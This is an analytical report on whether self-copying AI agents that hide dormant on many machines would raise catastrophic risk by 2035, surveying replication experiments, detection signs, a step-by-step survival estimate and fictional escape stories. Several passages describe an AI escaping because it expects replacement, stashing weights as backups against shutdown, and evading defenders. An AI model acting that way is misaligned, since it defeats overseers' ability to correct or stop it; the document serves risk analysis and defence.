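# Self-copying AI agents that lie dormant: would they raise the risk of catastrophe by 2035?

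## The scenario and what it assumes

A self-copying AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that can set up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Researchers were testing for this ability by 2023, as one way people might lose control of AI systems, and in 2026 several teams got agents to do it in experiments. In this report's scenario, an agent copies itself onto many computers, stays hidden and almost inactive for months, and resumes work when it receives an instruction.

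The scenario has four parts. Copying, or self-replication, puts a working agent on a new machine. Hiding keeps the machine's owner and the network's defenders from noticing it. During dormancy, the copy does little or nothing that could reveal it. Reactivation is its return to work, which an instruction, a date or an outside event can trigger. All four have to succeed on the same machines. An agent that spreads fast and conspicuously is a more familiar threat, and a hidden copy that never reactivates does little harm. Security firms call the time between a break-in and its discovery the dwell time. In this scenario, it has to last months on enough machines to affect the risk of catastrophe.

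### Weights, agents and worms

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model to produce output, which is called inference. For most capable models, inference requires a GPU, a chip that performs many multiplications at once. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and answer customers' requests from data centres. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

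A model on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a second program, called the scaffolding or harness, connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop. The harness gives the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of possible actions. The model writes down its chosen action, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the record, and the model chooses again. Copying an agent therefore means copying the harness, the instructions, and either the model or some means of accessing one.

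A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a user's help. A botnet is a large set of hijacked devices under common control. Its operator can leave the devices idle and use them later, so dormancy is not new. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that in 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and the NotPetya worm did more than $10 billion of damage. Each worm relied on a fixed set of software flaws, so repairing those flaws was enough to stop it from spreading. An AI agent acting as a worm could instead work out a separate attack for each machine it reached.

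### What a copy carries

People use "self-replication" for several arrangements, and the differences between them decide where a defender could intervene.

In the most self-sufficient arrangement, the copy brings its own weights. The largest open-weight model tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) is about 119 gigabytes and needs two data-centre GPUs, while the smaller ones run on a single GPU. Once transferred, such a copy depends on no outside service. Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a population of these copies has no central point to shut off. They also allow for a lighter variant in which the copy downloads the weights again from a public site, which works only while the site still offers the file.

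At the other extreme, the copy is a few text files. *Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which about 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one agent from another. The model runs elsewhere, usually with a company that charges for its use. The post estimates that a large model's weights take up about a terabyte, so even an agent with a megabyte of notes and history would be a millionth of the size. Copying the agent takes about a second. To keep running, though, it depends on the company to accept its requests, the hosting service to keep its server open, and somebody to pay. Refusing its requests or closing its server is only a partial remedy, because the agent could move to another provider or to an open-weight model.

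Guan and colleagues built a worm with an intermediate design. It placed a full model on each hijacked machine that had a suitable GPU, and weaker machines, including household devices, sent queries to those machines. A weaker machine loses access to the model if it is cut off from every machine that hosts one, but defenders may have to find many such hosts.

*Personality self-replicators* argues that the text-file kind is roughly as dangerous as computer viruses, which harm society but don't threaten civilisation. It considers the kind that carries its own weights far more dangerous, because only a very advanced model could copy its weights, and a model that advanced might be able to take over. But by May 2026 Air and colleagues had a model of 27 billion parameters, small by present standards, copying itself from server to server, so the ability to copy its own weights is now a poor sign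 of how powerful a model is.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, considers a related scenario in which organisations run agents openly and on purpose, but the agents contain a dormant harmful rule, either in the model's weights or in the memory and settings around it. A later message triggers the rule. Because thousands of customers may install the same product, the rule can reach many agents without a worm. Much of what Matsuoka finds about triggers also applies to hidden copies, but the defences differ because the owner in this scenario knows that the agent is there.

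### Stored copies and running copies

A copy stored on a disk uses no processor time and sends nothing over the network, but its size may still reveal it. A hundred gigabytes of unexplained data is hard to miss on an office laptop, though it could easily go unnoticed on a server that handles AI models all day. Because the stored copy is not running, it cannot follow events, judge when to act, or move when defenders get close. Some other software has to keep running to receive the instruction to activate it, and a small conventional program would be enough. The dormant AI therefore does nothing to hide itself, and is about as well hidden as ordinary malware with a very large file attached.

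A running copy can watch, plan and adapt, but it uses power, memory and network traffic. Air and colleagues list signs that could expose one, such as large file transfers, unusual GPU activity and new inference processes, but they note that these signs are routine wherever people work with AI models. That is a reason to expect detection to be patchy. The text-file kind uses very little local power when it runs and looks much like any other web application. But all its requests pass through the company that hosts the model, where someone can look for them.

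A copy of an agent has to be running to exercise judgement, so it cannot do so while staying as silent as a stored copy. A network might keep a few copies running and the rest in storage, but much would then depend on whether the running copies go unnoticed.

### Who gives the instruction

A human operator can give the order to wake. This is misuse, and it requires comparatively little of the AI, which only has to do what its operator wants. The operator can start from an open-weight model and doesn't need to steal anything. Air and colleagues think that both criminal groups and state-aligned groups have reasons to want such a tool, such as keeping a foothold in a network after the defenders have cleaned it. Armed forces could also be operators. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) treats agents of military origin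 as a danger in their own right.

The order can also come from another AI, or from a condition the agent set for itself before going dormant. These are cases of loss of control, and they assume much more than the misuse case does. Air and colleagues separate capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries at all. In the misuse case, an operator supplies the motive. Without an operator, the agent must be inclined both to spread and to wait, which means giving up whatever it could have done in the meantime. If it is one of the leading companies' secret models, it must first get its weights out of the company or recreate them. An agent that relies on a condition it set for itself must also choose that condition well, because it cannot reconsider while dormant.

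Misuse and loss of control can be hard to tell apart. Matsuoka notes that the party who plants a dormant rule may not be the one who triggers it, and that an outsider may discover the trigger. What began as misuse can also become loss of control if an operator can no longer command the copies he released.

### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

Sources define catastrophe at very different scales. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company's rules for deciding which precautions a model requires, set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model and that would not have happened otherwise. Dubber and Lazar put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, at the lower end of the catastrophic scale. Forecasters often ask about the death of more than 10% of the world's population, which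 would now be over 800 million people. From here on, "catastrophe" means this 10% threshold unless another is given.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts loss of control by how severe it is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" causes less economic damage than US agencies require for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great expense. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. The bounded category is broad enough to include a botnet that takes a year and a fortune to clean up and, apparently, an event that kills a tenth of humanity but leaves the rest able to recover. The paper also finds that existing definitions differ on whether loss of control must be irreversible.

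The choice of threshold can decide the answer. NotPetya, which used no AI, did about a twentieth of the damage at the lower end of "hundreds of billions of dollars". A more adaptable worm that activated everywhere on the same day could plausibly close that gap, so cyber damage alone is reason enough to consider the scenario under Anthropic's 2023 threshold. To meet the 10% threshold, the broken or hijacked computers would also have to lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. Kinniment and colleagues mention one way this might happen, in which a large population of copies improves its own skill at designing biological weapons. The probability of that link to mass deaths then matters at least as much as anything about copying or hiding.

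### From the first tests to the experiments of 2026

The idea in its present form comes largely from ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a 2023 study, Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals defined autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as an AI agent's ability to make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new systems and improve itself there, and change course when a plan fails. They left out the ability to escape from the developer because they wanted the definition to cover models whose weights someone had already leaked or stolen. They worried about what a system might do with "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies". The agents they tested completed only the easiest tasks.

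Anthropic's policy of September 2023, which drew on advice from ARC Evals, listed "autonomy and replication" alongside misuse as a source of catastrophic risk, and made early signs of self-replication one of two grounds for stricter safeguards. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a larger set of tests, *RepliBench*, which divides the problem into obtaining weights, obtaining resources, replicating onto new computers, and persistence, meaning keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control for extended periods. Persistence is the closest these early tests come to dormancy, and models at the time did badly at it. AISI was restrained about the stakes, which it described as ranging from a particularly malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

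Full demonstrations followed in 2026, from Air and colleagues at Palisade Research in May and from Guan and colleagues, mostly in Toronto, in June. In October, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic reported that small models might be months away from replicating on cheap household devices. Companies had meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic downgraded it in 2024 to a checkpoint that does not by itself require a stricter level of safeguards, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for that level, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

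The spring and summer experiments tested copying. Guan and colleagues let their worm run for seven days at a time and deliberately gave it no means of concealing its traces, so their results provide little evidence about whether an agent could stay hidden for months. Matsuoka searched the public record up to 5 August 2026 and found examples of each element of his scenario, but no case that combined them all. He warns against treating evidence for each element as evidence for the whole scenario, and the warning also applies to hidden copies.

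### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The scenario raises two questions. The first is whether dormant, self-copying agents would cause additional harm, which requires comparing a world that contains them with an otherwise similar world that does not. The second is whether learning that they exist should change an estimate of the risk by 2035, which depends on what the estimate already included. A forecaster who already assumed that somebody would build such agents has counted their harm and learns little from the news. A forecaster who thought them impossible has to revise that belief and at least one other.

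If the agents are discovered, their hiding has at least partly failed, and defenders can then act. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, an Alignment Forum post, compares several published stories about AIs that escape. In some, the escaped systems stay largely undetected. In another, the first to escape are crude and widely known, and they do less damage, which the post tentatively attributes to better preparation. These stories are fiction and can't establish how often such things would happen, but they illustrate a coherent possibility that discovering harmful agents could leave a well-informed estimate of catastrophe risk unchanged, or even lower it.

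## Arguments for and against a rise in catastrophic risk

Few people who argue about self-copying agents deny that an agent can copy itself. They disagree about what a population of copies could do, how well people would respond, and how much of the danger would exist without self-copying agents. Most of them have in mind active agents that earn money, break into systems and keep spreading, and some of their arguments are weaker when applied to dormant agents, while others are stronger.

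### Why hidden copies might raise the risk

A company can stop a model that runs only in its own data centre, but nobody can stop every copy at once when they are scattered over machines with thousands of owners, some in countries that won't cooperate. If people are safe from a dangerous agent only while they can switch it off, scattering it makes it more dangerous. Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that once an agent can earn enough to fund itself and avoid detection, removing it everywhere would cost too much, because copies could hibernate on local computers and a single survivor could start the spread again. Shutting down the internet would gradually starve cities, whose supplies depend on it. The shutdown might not stop the copies either, since the agent in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication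 with no human intervention* (2025) carried its own weights and could survive on a local network with no outside connection.

Segerie estimated a 60% chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control if an agent can fully adapt, hide and resist shutdown. This is one person's judgement about an agent far more capable than any that existed when he wrote. The estimate covers only loss of control, which he expected to come long before any mass death.

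However, defenders may not need to remove every copy. Nobody has eradicated computer viruses, but societies keep the damage tolerable. Both sides can accept that some copies would survive a clean-up, but they disagree about whether those copies would stay weak. A copy does not become more capable while it sits unused on a disk.

Secrecy also lets the agents multiply before defenders notice and respond. Each copy can make more copies, so the longer they go unnoticed, the more there are when the response begins. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using public information to detect escaped AI systems, describes a hypothetical case in which an agent inside an AI company spends several weeks requesting extra computing power in ways that look legitimate. The agent copies its weights to outside servers and pays for more computing with rewards it earns by reporting software flaws.

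But every new copy is another chance of discovery. Suppose each one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the whole network, independently of the rest. A network of 1,000 copies then has about a 37% chance of staying secret, and a network of 10,000 has about one chance in 22,000. The real odds depend on what people do with the copies they find. A technician might delete an odd program and tell nobody, which leaves the rest of the network hidden, or send a sample to a security firm, which may expose all of it. Dormancy helps only once the copies are in place, because the agent has to be active to carry out the break-ins.

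Another argument is that copies in thousands of organisations could do more harm by all attacking within the same hour than by making the same attacks over a year, because repair crews, security firms and backup systems can handle only so many emergencies at once. One of the stories that *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares is an extreme case, in which an AI hijacks a billion devices. However, copies that act together need a shared date or signal, and defenders who capture one copy may learn it. Identical copies also have identical weaknesses. An agent could vary its copies to avoid this, but that would make them harder to coordinate. The argument's weakest premise is that a simultaneous attack on computers would overwhelm recovery, because WannaCry and NotPetya both struck many organisations within days and the victims rebuilt.

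The argument most specific to dormancy concerns early warning. Many people expect dangerous AI to cause small, visible harms first, and expect those harms to persuade governments to act. A dormant copy causes no such harms, so if governments wait for them before preparing, they will be unprepared for an agent that lies dormant until it can do great harm. Segerie said his main uncertainty was whether a convincing warning would come before it was too late to respond.

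The warning would disappear, though, only if every agent of this kind were good at hiding, including the first ones and those that other people build. That seems unlikely, because the earliest replicators will probably be clumsy enough to alert people to the better ones to come. The worrying case is a first agent that is already very capable, such as a secret model that escapes from a leading company before weaker models have caused any trouble.

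### Whether selection would favour hiding

The last argument for a rise is that evolution could make the agents harder to find. Selection needs copies that differ from one another, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of descendants. A computer can copy a weights file exactly, so the differences have to come from elsewhere, such as an agent editing its own instructions, adding to its notes or retraining itself. If defenders remove the copies that are easy to find, the ones that are hard to find will remain, even if nobody designed them that way. Segerie pointed to a computer simulation of evolution in which organisms came to play dead to avoid elimination.

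Language models can evolve in this sense, at least in a laboratory. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes populations of 20 agents, each with a slightly different version of an instruction to answer arithmetic questions for customers. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt. The populations developed undesirable traits that the experiment did not directly reward, because those traits accompanied profitable ones. The result shows that selection can act on an agent's instructions, but it provides little evidence about whether agents could keep a population going by themselves, because the experimenters ran the market and supplied the replacements.

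*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a simple model of how human control affects such a population. Suppose an agent that follows its own aims would leave *m* copies, and an agent aligned with human wishes leaves *m*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share it gives up by being aligned. People inspect the agents and impose a penalty *π* on the self-directed ones, which reduces their copies to *m*(1 − *π*). With perfect inspection, aligned agents leave more copies whenever *π* is larger than *c*. If *c* is 10%, any penalty above 10% is enough. If inspectors catch only half of the self-directed agents, the penalty must be above 20%, and higher still if they sometimes punish aligned agents by mistake. The model also allows for agents that put on a display for the inspectors or escape them.

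Lying dormant is one way for an agent to escape removal, but people who worry about selection tend to overlook that a dormant agent makes no copies of itself. Suppose active copies double every month. After six months, one active copy has become 64, while one dormant copy is still one. Dormancy leaves more survivors only if defenders remove more than 63 of every 64 active copies and miss the dormant one. It also slows evolution, because a lineage that lies dormant for six months between rounds of copying completes fewer than twenty rounds by 2035.

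A 2026 exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* began with a paper on "evolvable AI" by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, they warned that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will favour systems that escape control. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that today's systems are domesticated, because people choose to build and keep useful, docile models, much as breeders choose dogs. He accepts that evolution in the wild could produce AI systems with drives of their own, but "after millions of rounds of selection and reproduction". He adds that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less lethal with time.

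Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, respond that breeders can be fooled, because developers judge a complex model by its behaviour, and tests can miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also see the experiments in which agents copied themselves as a possible first step from breeding to uncontrolled evolution. Since the worst outcome is the collapse of society, they want regulators to act on the worst case that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that such precaution ignores what people lose by giving up a technology, though he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

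Boudry's argument is stronger for blind selection and for the years before 2035. Twenty rounds are far too few to produce new drives by chance. An agent that redesigns itself on purpose could change much faster, but those changes would come from its skill as a designer, and selection would only decide which designs survive.

### Why they might add little

One argument against a rise in catastrophic risk is that copying alone does not kill anyone. A thousand copies of a model that cannot cause mass death have a thousand times as much working time, but they may still be unable to cause it. On this view, replication should worry people only when a model already has other, dangerous abilities. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which deals with threats to the United States, similarly treats replication as one ability that becomes a state-level threat when combined with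 others, such as deception and skill with cyber or biological weapons.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, gives the contrary view, citing METR for the claim that replication differs from other dangerous abilities because it puts an AI system beyond human oversight, where monitoring a company's customers or closing a server no longer works. The disputed premise is that oversight is what prevents a given model from causing mass harm. The argument is therefore good where a company's safeguards are the main protection, but poor for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring.

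Critics also point to computing power. An AI system's influence depends on how capable it is and how many copies can run, and both depend on hardware. The leading companies have vastly more of it than a thief could assemble. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* mentions that Microsoft and OpenAI had discussed a single computer costing $100 billion. A commenter on Segerie's essay argues that, to stay relevant, escaped agents would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies do, with far less computing power, while constantly evading detection. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would attract police attention. The commenter thinks a superintelligence might manage all this but a system of roughly human ability would not, and that people should worry more about the millions of models that companies deliberately use for sensitive work.

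This is a strong argument against a rogue population overtaking the leading developers, but a weaker one against a population doing harm once, because a single attack doesn't require matching the developers' resources. Agents that hack well might also steal a company's progress instead of doing the research themselves. The gap could also narrow if governments paused AI development and the hidden agents carried on, although a government able to enforce a pause could probably restrict the agents' hardware as well. Dormant agents would fall further behind, because a copy that isn't running does no research.

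A dormant copy also becomes outdated, because its weights stay fixed while defenders repair software and buy better models. Air and colleagues cite an estimate by METR that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the newest models would be able to handle tasks nearly three times as long after a copy had been dormant for six months, and eight times as long after a year.

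The argument about ageing is weaker when a copy's success after waking doesn't depend on its own skill. A copy already inside a network doesn't have to break in again, and a human operator could send it newer weights along with the order to wake. An agent that consists of a few text files doesn't age in the same way, because it calls whatever model is available that day, but it depends on the company that offers the model, whose checks will also have improved. Ageing is therefore the greatest handicap for an agent that carries its own weights and has nobody to update it, as in the loss-of-control version of the scenario.

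Human attackers can already hide a program on many machines and activate it later. If they have had this ability for decades without causing a catastrophe, any extra risk from a dormant AI agent comes from the AI rather than from the hiding. Boudry calls computer worms and viruses a natural experiment in self-propagating software. They have been spreading since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, and have not come close to causing civilisation to collapse, partly because an industry has grown up to fight them.

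The history of hidden software is reassuring about programs that follow fixed instructions, but an agent can adapt and requires less of its operator. Air and colleagues expect that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents, whereas hidden networks on this scale have so far taken skilled people to build and run. The history is therefore better evidence of how societies cope with hidden software in general than of how much difference adaptability makes.

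Similarly, millions of people can already download a capable open-weight model, so a hidden copy of the same model gives the world no new ability. It does add a position inside someone else's network and free use of their hardware, which for an ordinary open-weight model probably means more cybercrime. The argument fails for a secret model that is much more capable than any public one, because every hidden copy then puts a dangerous ability somewhere new, where someone else may find it. Segerie also argues that wide availability is one reason clean-up is hopeless, since anyone can download the model and start again.

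Finally, a visible outbreak could do some good by persuading governments to check who rents computing power, and companies to repair old systems, before a more dangerous agent appears. But it is doubtful that people would notice in time, since dormancy is meant to prevent that, or that they would respond well. Segerie doubted that societies would handle early replicators any better than they handled Covid. In the story about the billion hijacked devices, an attempt to lock down the internet shuts out law-abiding companies, causes a recession and misses most of the AI's networks. A half-finished clean-up could also leave behind the copies that hide best.

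### METR's threat model and what has changed

METR's 2023 definition of autonomous replication and adaptation describes a chain in which money buys computing power, which runs more copies. Anthropic's version put more weight on exploiting software flaws, deceiving people, and surviving if nobody steps in to stop the model. According to the reply under Segerie's essay, METR's group meant replication mainly as a benchmark, something easy to measure that tends to accompany more dangerous abilities, and others later mistook it for a danger in itself.

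Whether an active population grows depends largely on money. Segerie gave the example of a GPU that costs $1 an hour. An agent that earns less than that runs out of funds. If it instead earns $1.10 an hour, and a new copy needs $24 to cover its first day before it earns anything, the agent saves $2.40 a day and can launch a copy every ten days. The population then doubles every ten days until it runs short of customers, victims or GPUs. Segerie expected such a population to level off, though he did not say at what size. Long-range estimates of the population are very fragile because a small change in hourly earnings, from just below the rent to just above it, is enough to turn extinction into exponential growth.

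This arithmetic doesn't apply to dormant copies on hijacked machines, which pay no rent and so survive without earning money. But these copies don't help the network grow. A hidden network would probably need active copies to spread it as well as dormant ones, and the active copies would face all the problems of money and exposure described in the chain.

Several of the abilities that a self-copying agent would need have improved since 2024. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built AISI's *RepliBench* tests, concluded in 2025 that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many parts of the task. AISI's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and by May 2026 Air and colleagues had gotten agents to break into servers and install themselves there.

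Agents can also work alone for longer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* estimates that autonomous replication requires the ability to do tasks that take weeks, and notes that in August 2025 GPT-5 succeeded half the time at software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach about 36 hours by December 2026, close to a working week, and another year at the same pace would take it well past the survey's threshold. The threshold is only an estimate. Breaking into a server turned out to need much less than weeks of independent work, but running a business for months while people try to shut it down may need more.

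Earning money is still the step that agents are least certain to manage. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that try to support themselves by trading on prediction markets, doing gig work, issuing cryptocurrency tokens and applying for jobs. Many fail and some succeed, though hype makes the successes hard to judge, according to the post. Agents' motive to replicate has changed less than their ability to do so. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as the scores rose. Progress since 2024 has therefore increased the plausibility of misuse more than that of loss of control.

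### A fictional forecast of a rogue population

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it builds increasingly capable models. Alvin Ånestrand wrote a variant, *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, in which AI agents escape human control much earlier. It starts in mid-2026, when a developer releases an open-weight model that can replicate over the internet. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately send it out with money and instructions.

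By November 2026, the story has about 100,000 rogue agents. Ånestrand assigns 70% to making money, 20% to cyberwarfare for states, 7% to miscellaneous aims and 3% to destruction. Governments cannot remove them all without closing most data centres, so they go after the most harmful first. The population reaches about a million in early 2027, after a stronger model called Agent-2 leaks, and 1.7 million by mid-year. A pandemic begins in August 2027, and the story leaves open whether terrorists or careless researchers made the pathogen. In October, OpenBrain's most advanced model, Agent-4, escapes because it expects the company to replace it. The United States and China respond by building a superintelligence together. Agent-4's successor, outmatched but able to do great harm, accepts a settlement that gives it territory in space.

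The first date in Ånestrand's story has now passed, and nothing close to 100,000 rogue agents has come to public notice. That counts against the story's timing, because most of its agents are busy and conspicuous. It is weaker evidence about hidden agents, which by definition would go unnoticed.

The causes of harm in the story are more useful than its dates. Agent-2 leaks partly because it rents computing power on its own. A cloud provider notices the unusual activity, and the provider or one of its employees copies the weights and sells them. Terrorists then use Agent-2 to work on a pathogen. The self-copying agent contributes to the harm by leaving dangerous weights on machines where other people can take them. Hidden copies of a secret model could lead to the same harm even if they never became active, because whoever found one could run it.

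Ånestrand is fairly cautious about numbers. In a comment on the story, he explained that he had at first expected larger effects, but that a model as large as Agent-2 needs too much hardware for the rogue population to exceed a few million. In the story, the rogue agents also fall behind the companies' models, which is consistent with the argument from computing power. The repeated crises create the political will for cooperation, so the visible agents leave the world better prepared for Agent-4.

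### Agents that consist of text files

*Personality self-replicators* argues that OpenClaw and similar agents pose a less dramatic danger. In a harmless example, a user asks her agent to copy itself, and while she sleeps it rents a server through her account, installs the public software, transfers the files and starts the copy. This becomes a problem when the user stops paying attention, or when the copy runs somewhere no particular person controls. One project, Moltbunker, advertised hosting of that kind for AI agents. According to the post, Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but somebody could build a working version within a year.

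Besides closing servers and refusing requests, people could stop these agents by cutting off their funds or exploiting security flaws in their software, though an agent that lost one cryptocurrency token could switch to another. The post estimates that stopping an agent would range from simple, if it runs on an ordinary server, to very difficult, if it uses an open-weight model on hosting without a central owner. It recommends that hosting firms, model companies and payment firms make plans early, while these agents are few and vary little.

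The post predicts scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power. It concludes that these agents are not a likely existential threat and might be useful practice for dealing with something worse. When the post appeared, only the most sophisticated models could keep such an agent running, so the companies selling those models could stop it. Their ability to do so weakens as open-weight models improve, and the post acknowledges that the danger from these agents may eventually merge with the danger from escaped models.

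Dormant agents that rely on a company's model are small and therefore harder to find, but they risk being detected when they wake. If thousands of identical agents began sending requests to one company on the same morning, the company would have a good chance of spotting them and could refuse them all. An operator who wanted a network that would work without anyone's permission would choose copies that carry their own model weights, even though they are easier to find.

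### Routes from hidden copies to catastrophe

Every argument so far leaves out how hundreds of millions of people would die. Writers on the subject describe three main ways this could happen, and each requires much more than replication.

The most direct route to catastrophe is an attack on infrastructure, in which copies in many organisations activate at the same time and shut down electricity, water, ports and hospitals. The copies would need to get from ordinary computers to the ones that control physical equipment. They would also need to understand many different plant designs, since an attack that works on one may do nothing to another. A water company's control computers are unlikely to have a suitable GPU, so the agent would have to run on a more powerful machine that can reach them. In Ånestrand's story, most such attacks fail because the agents hack about as well as human professionals.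 They succeed more often against targets that human attackers leave alone, such as disaster relief, and poorer countries suffer most.

Even a successful attack would usually cause an outage that engineers could repair. To kill a tenth of humanity, the damage would have to last long enough for food, clean water and medicine to run out across much of the world. That would probably require destroying equipment that takes months to replace and then hindering the repairs. Hidden copies would make it easier to surprise defenders and time the attack. They might also help hinder repairs if some stayed dormant through the first attack and activated during the recovery. An attack of this kind seems well capable of causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the scale of Anthropic's 2023 threshold, but reaching the 10% threshold would take far greater damage.

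A biological weapon could kill that many people without any lasting damage to computers. The obstacles are physical, because somebody has to obtain materials, do laboratory work, test the result and release it. In Ånestrand's story, a terrorist group with several copies of Agent-2 still needs months, because its equipment is old and the model cannot do the experiments for it. In another story from *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, an AI tricks scientists into running its tests by presenting the work as Alzheimer's research, and it relies on criminal groups, cults and advanced robots for much of the rest. The number of copies hardly matters for such an attack, because a handful of running copies could give all the advice a laboratory could use, and an operator could run them on his own hardware without hiding any on other people's. Hidden copies would raise the risk mainly if they kept a dangerous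 model available after its developer had withdrawn it, or carried it to people who could not otherwise get it.

In the third route, hidden copies support a larger AI takeover. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists ways an AI system outside human control might gain power, including persuading people, offering advanced weapons to countries that lack them, and building secret entry points into the technology it makes for its allies. These methods require people and governments to come to depend on the AI, but they don't require a large number of copies.

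AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes how an AI might use copies of itself. Its version of Agent-4 also expects a shutdown, but regards copying its own weights to outside computers as a last resort, because that would leave it with little computing power, no alibi if caught and no powerful allies. Instead, it lets Chinese hackers steal it and allies with the AI that in practice runs China's leading AI company. Agent-4 secretly sends its weights to a few cryptocurrency-mining sites and regional data centres only when that company is also about to freeze it. From there it arranges a public leak and offers its services to dozens of governments, which have the hardware it needs.

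In this story the hidden copies serve as backups. They do no harm where they are, and there need not be many of them, but because of them two shutdowns fail to end the threat. This is the best use for dormancy that anyone has described, since a backup only has to survive until it is needed. It also assumes the most about the AI, which must be hostile to its developers, better than human experts at many kinds of work, and persuasive enough to win over heads of government. An AI with these qualities would be extremely dangerous even without a backup. The hidden copies lower the chance that people who discover the danger in time can still end it by switching the AI off.

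## Tests of the separate skills the scenario requires

Hidden copies could lead to catastrophe only if they run, last for months and reactivate at the right time. Since 2023 researchers have tested these skills, mostly one at a time. There is strong evidence that AI agents can install a copy, but little evidence that they can keep one hidden.

### A chain of seven steps

An agent has to obtain a model's weights and a machine, then install and run a copy there. The copy has to persist through restarts, updates and routine disk clean-ups, stay unnoticed, and wake at the right moment. For the network to grow or replace lost copies, existing copies have to repeat the process.

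The chance that an attempt reaches waking is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps worked. The numbers below are invented. They describe an agent that uses an open-weight model and tries to put one copy on one machine for six months.

| Step | Chance, if earlier steps worked | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain weights | 100% | 100% |
| Obtain a machine | 50% | 50% |
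| Install and run a copy | 80% | 40% |
| Persist | 50% | 20% |
| Stay unnoticed | 30% | 6% |
| Wake correctly | 90% | 5.4% |

Although no single step looks hopeless, about 19 in 20 attempts fail. Making every break-in succeed would only double the overall success rate, while raising the chance of staying unnoticed from 30% to 90% would triple it.

A low success rate matters less for a software agent, because it can keep trying. With these numbers, an agent that tries 20 machines has a 67% chance of getting at least one working copy, and one that tries 1,000 machines gets 54 on average. Poor scores on tests of break-ins or installation are therefore only weakly reassuring.

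That calculation assumes that each machine's outcome is independent of the others. Suppose instead that the 30% is the chance that no defender anywhere learns to recognise the program, and that once one defender does, everybody removes it. With 1,000 machines, the agent then has a 30% chance of waking about 180 copies and a 70% chance of waking none. The average is still 54, but adding targets cannot raise the chance of success above 30%. Extra targets also would not help with waking if every copy carries the same faulty instruction. Retries help most with obtaining machines and installing copies, where a failure often causes only a delay.

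Multiplying scores from separate tests can also underestimate how often an agent would succeed at every step. If an agent can break into half of all machines and install itself on half of all machines, the product is 25%. But if the machines that are easy to break into are also the ones where installation is easy, the true figure could be close to 50%.

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper that ranks agents by how little they depend on people, persistence becomes practical for an active population when new copies appear faster than people take old ones down. A dormant network makes no new copies, so it can only shrink. If it loses 5% of its copies a month, 74% remain after six months; at 20% a month, 26% remain. Many of the losses may be accidental, as when a company replaces an old server without learning what was on it. A network that starts out large can withstand these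 losses for a while, but how long it can wait depends mainly on the rate of removal.

### The first tests, in 2023

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each of them 12 tasks. The easiest was to search a computer's files for a password. Among the hardest was a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. When a model refused a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to do it, because the aim was to measure ability. The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs. On eight of the 12 tasks, all four agents failed, although the researchers considered the tasks easier than real-world replication.

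Two of those eight tasks are steps in the chain. No agent managed to install a small open-source model on a rented server, even with an account provided. No agent could make its own program restart automatically after a shutdown, which is about the simplest form of waking. Two of the four agents never started the scheduling service that their solution relied on, and another got stuck trying to contact a hosting company's support desk. The fourth guessed wrongly where its program was and issued a command that could have killed the real program if it had been running on that machine.

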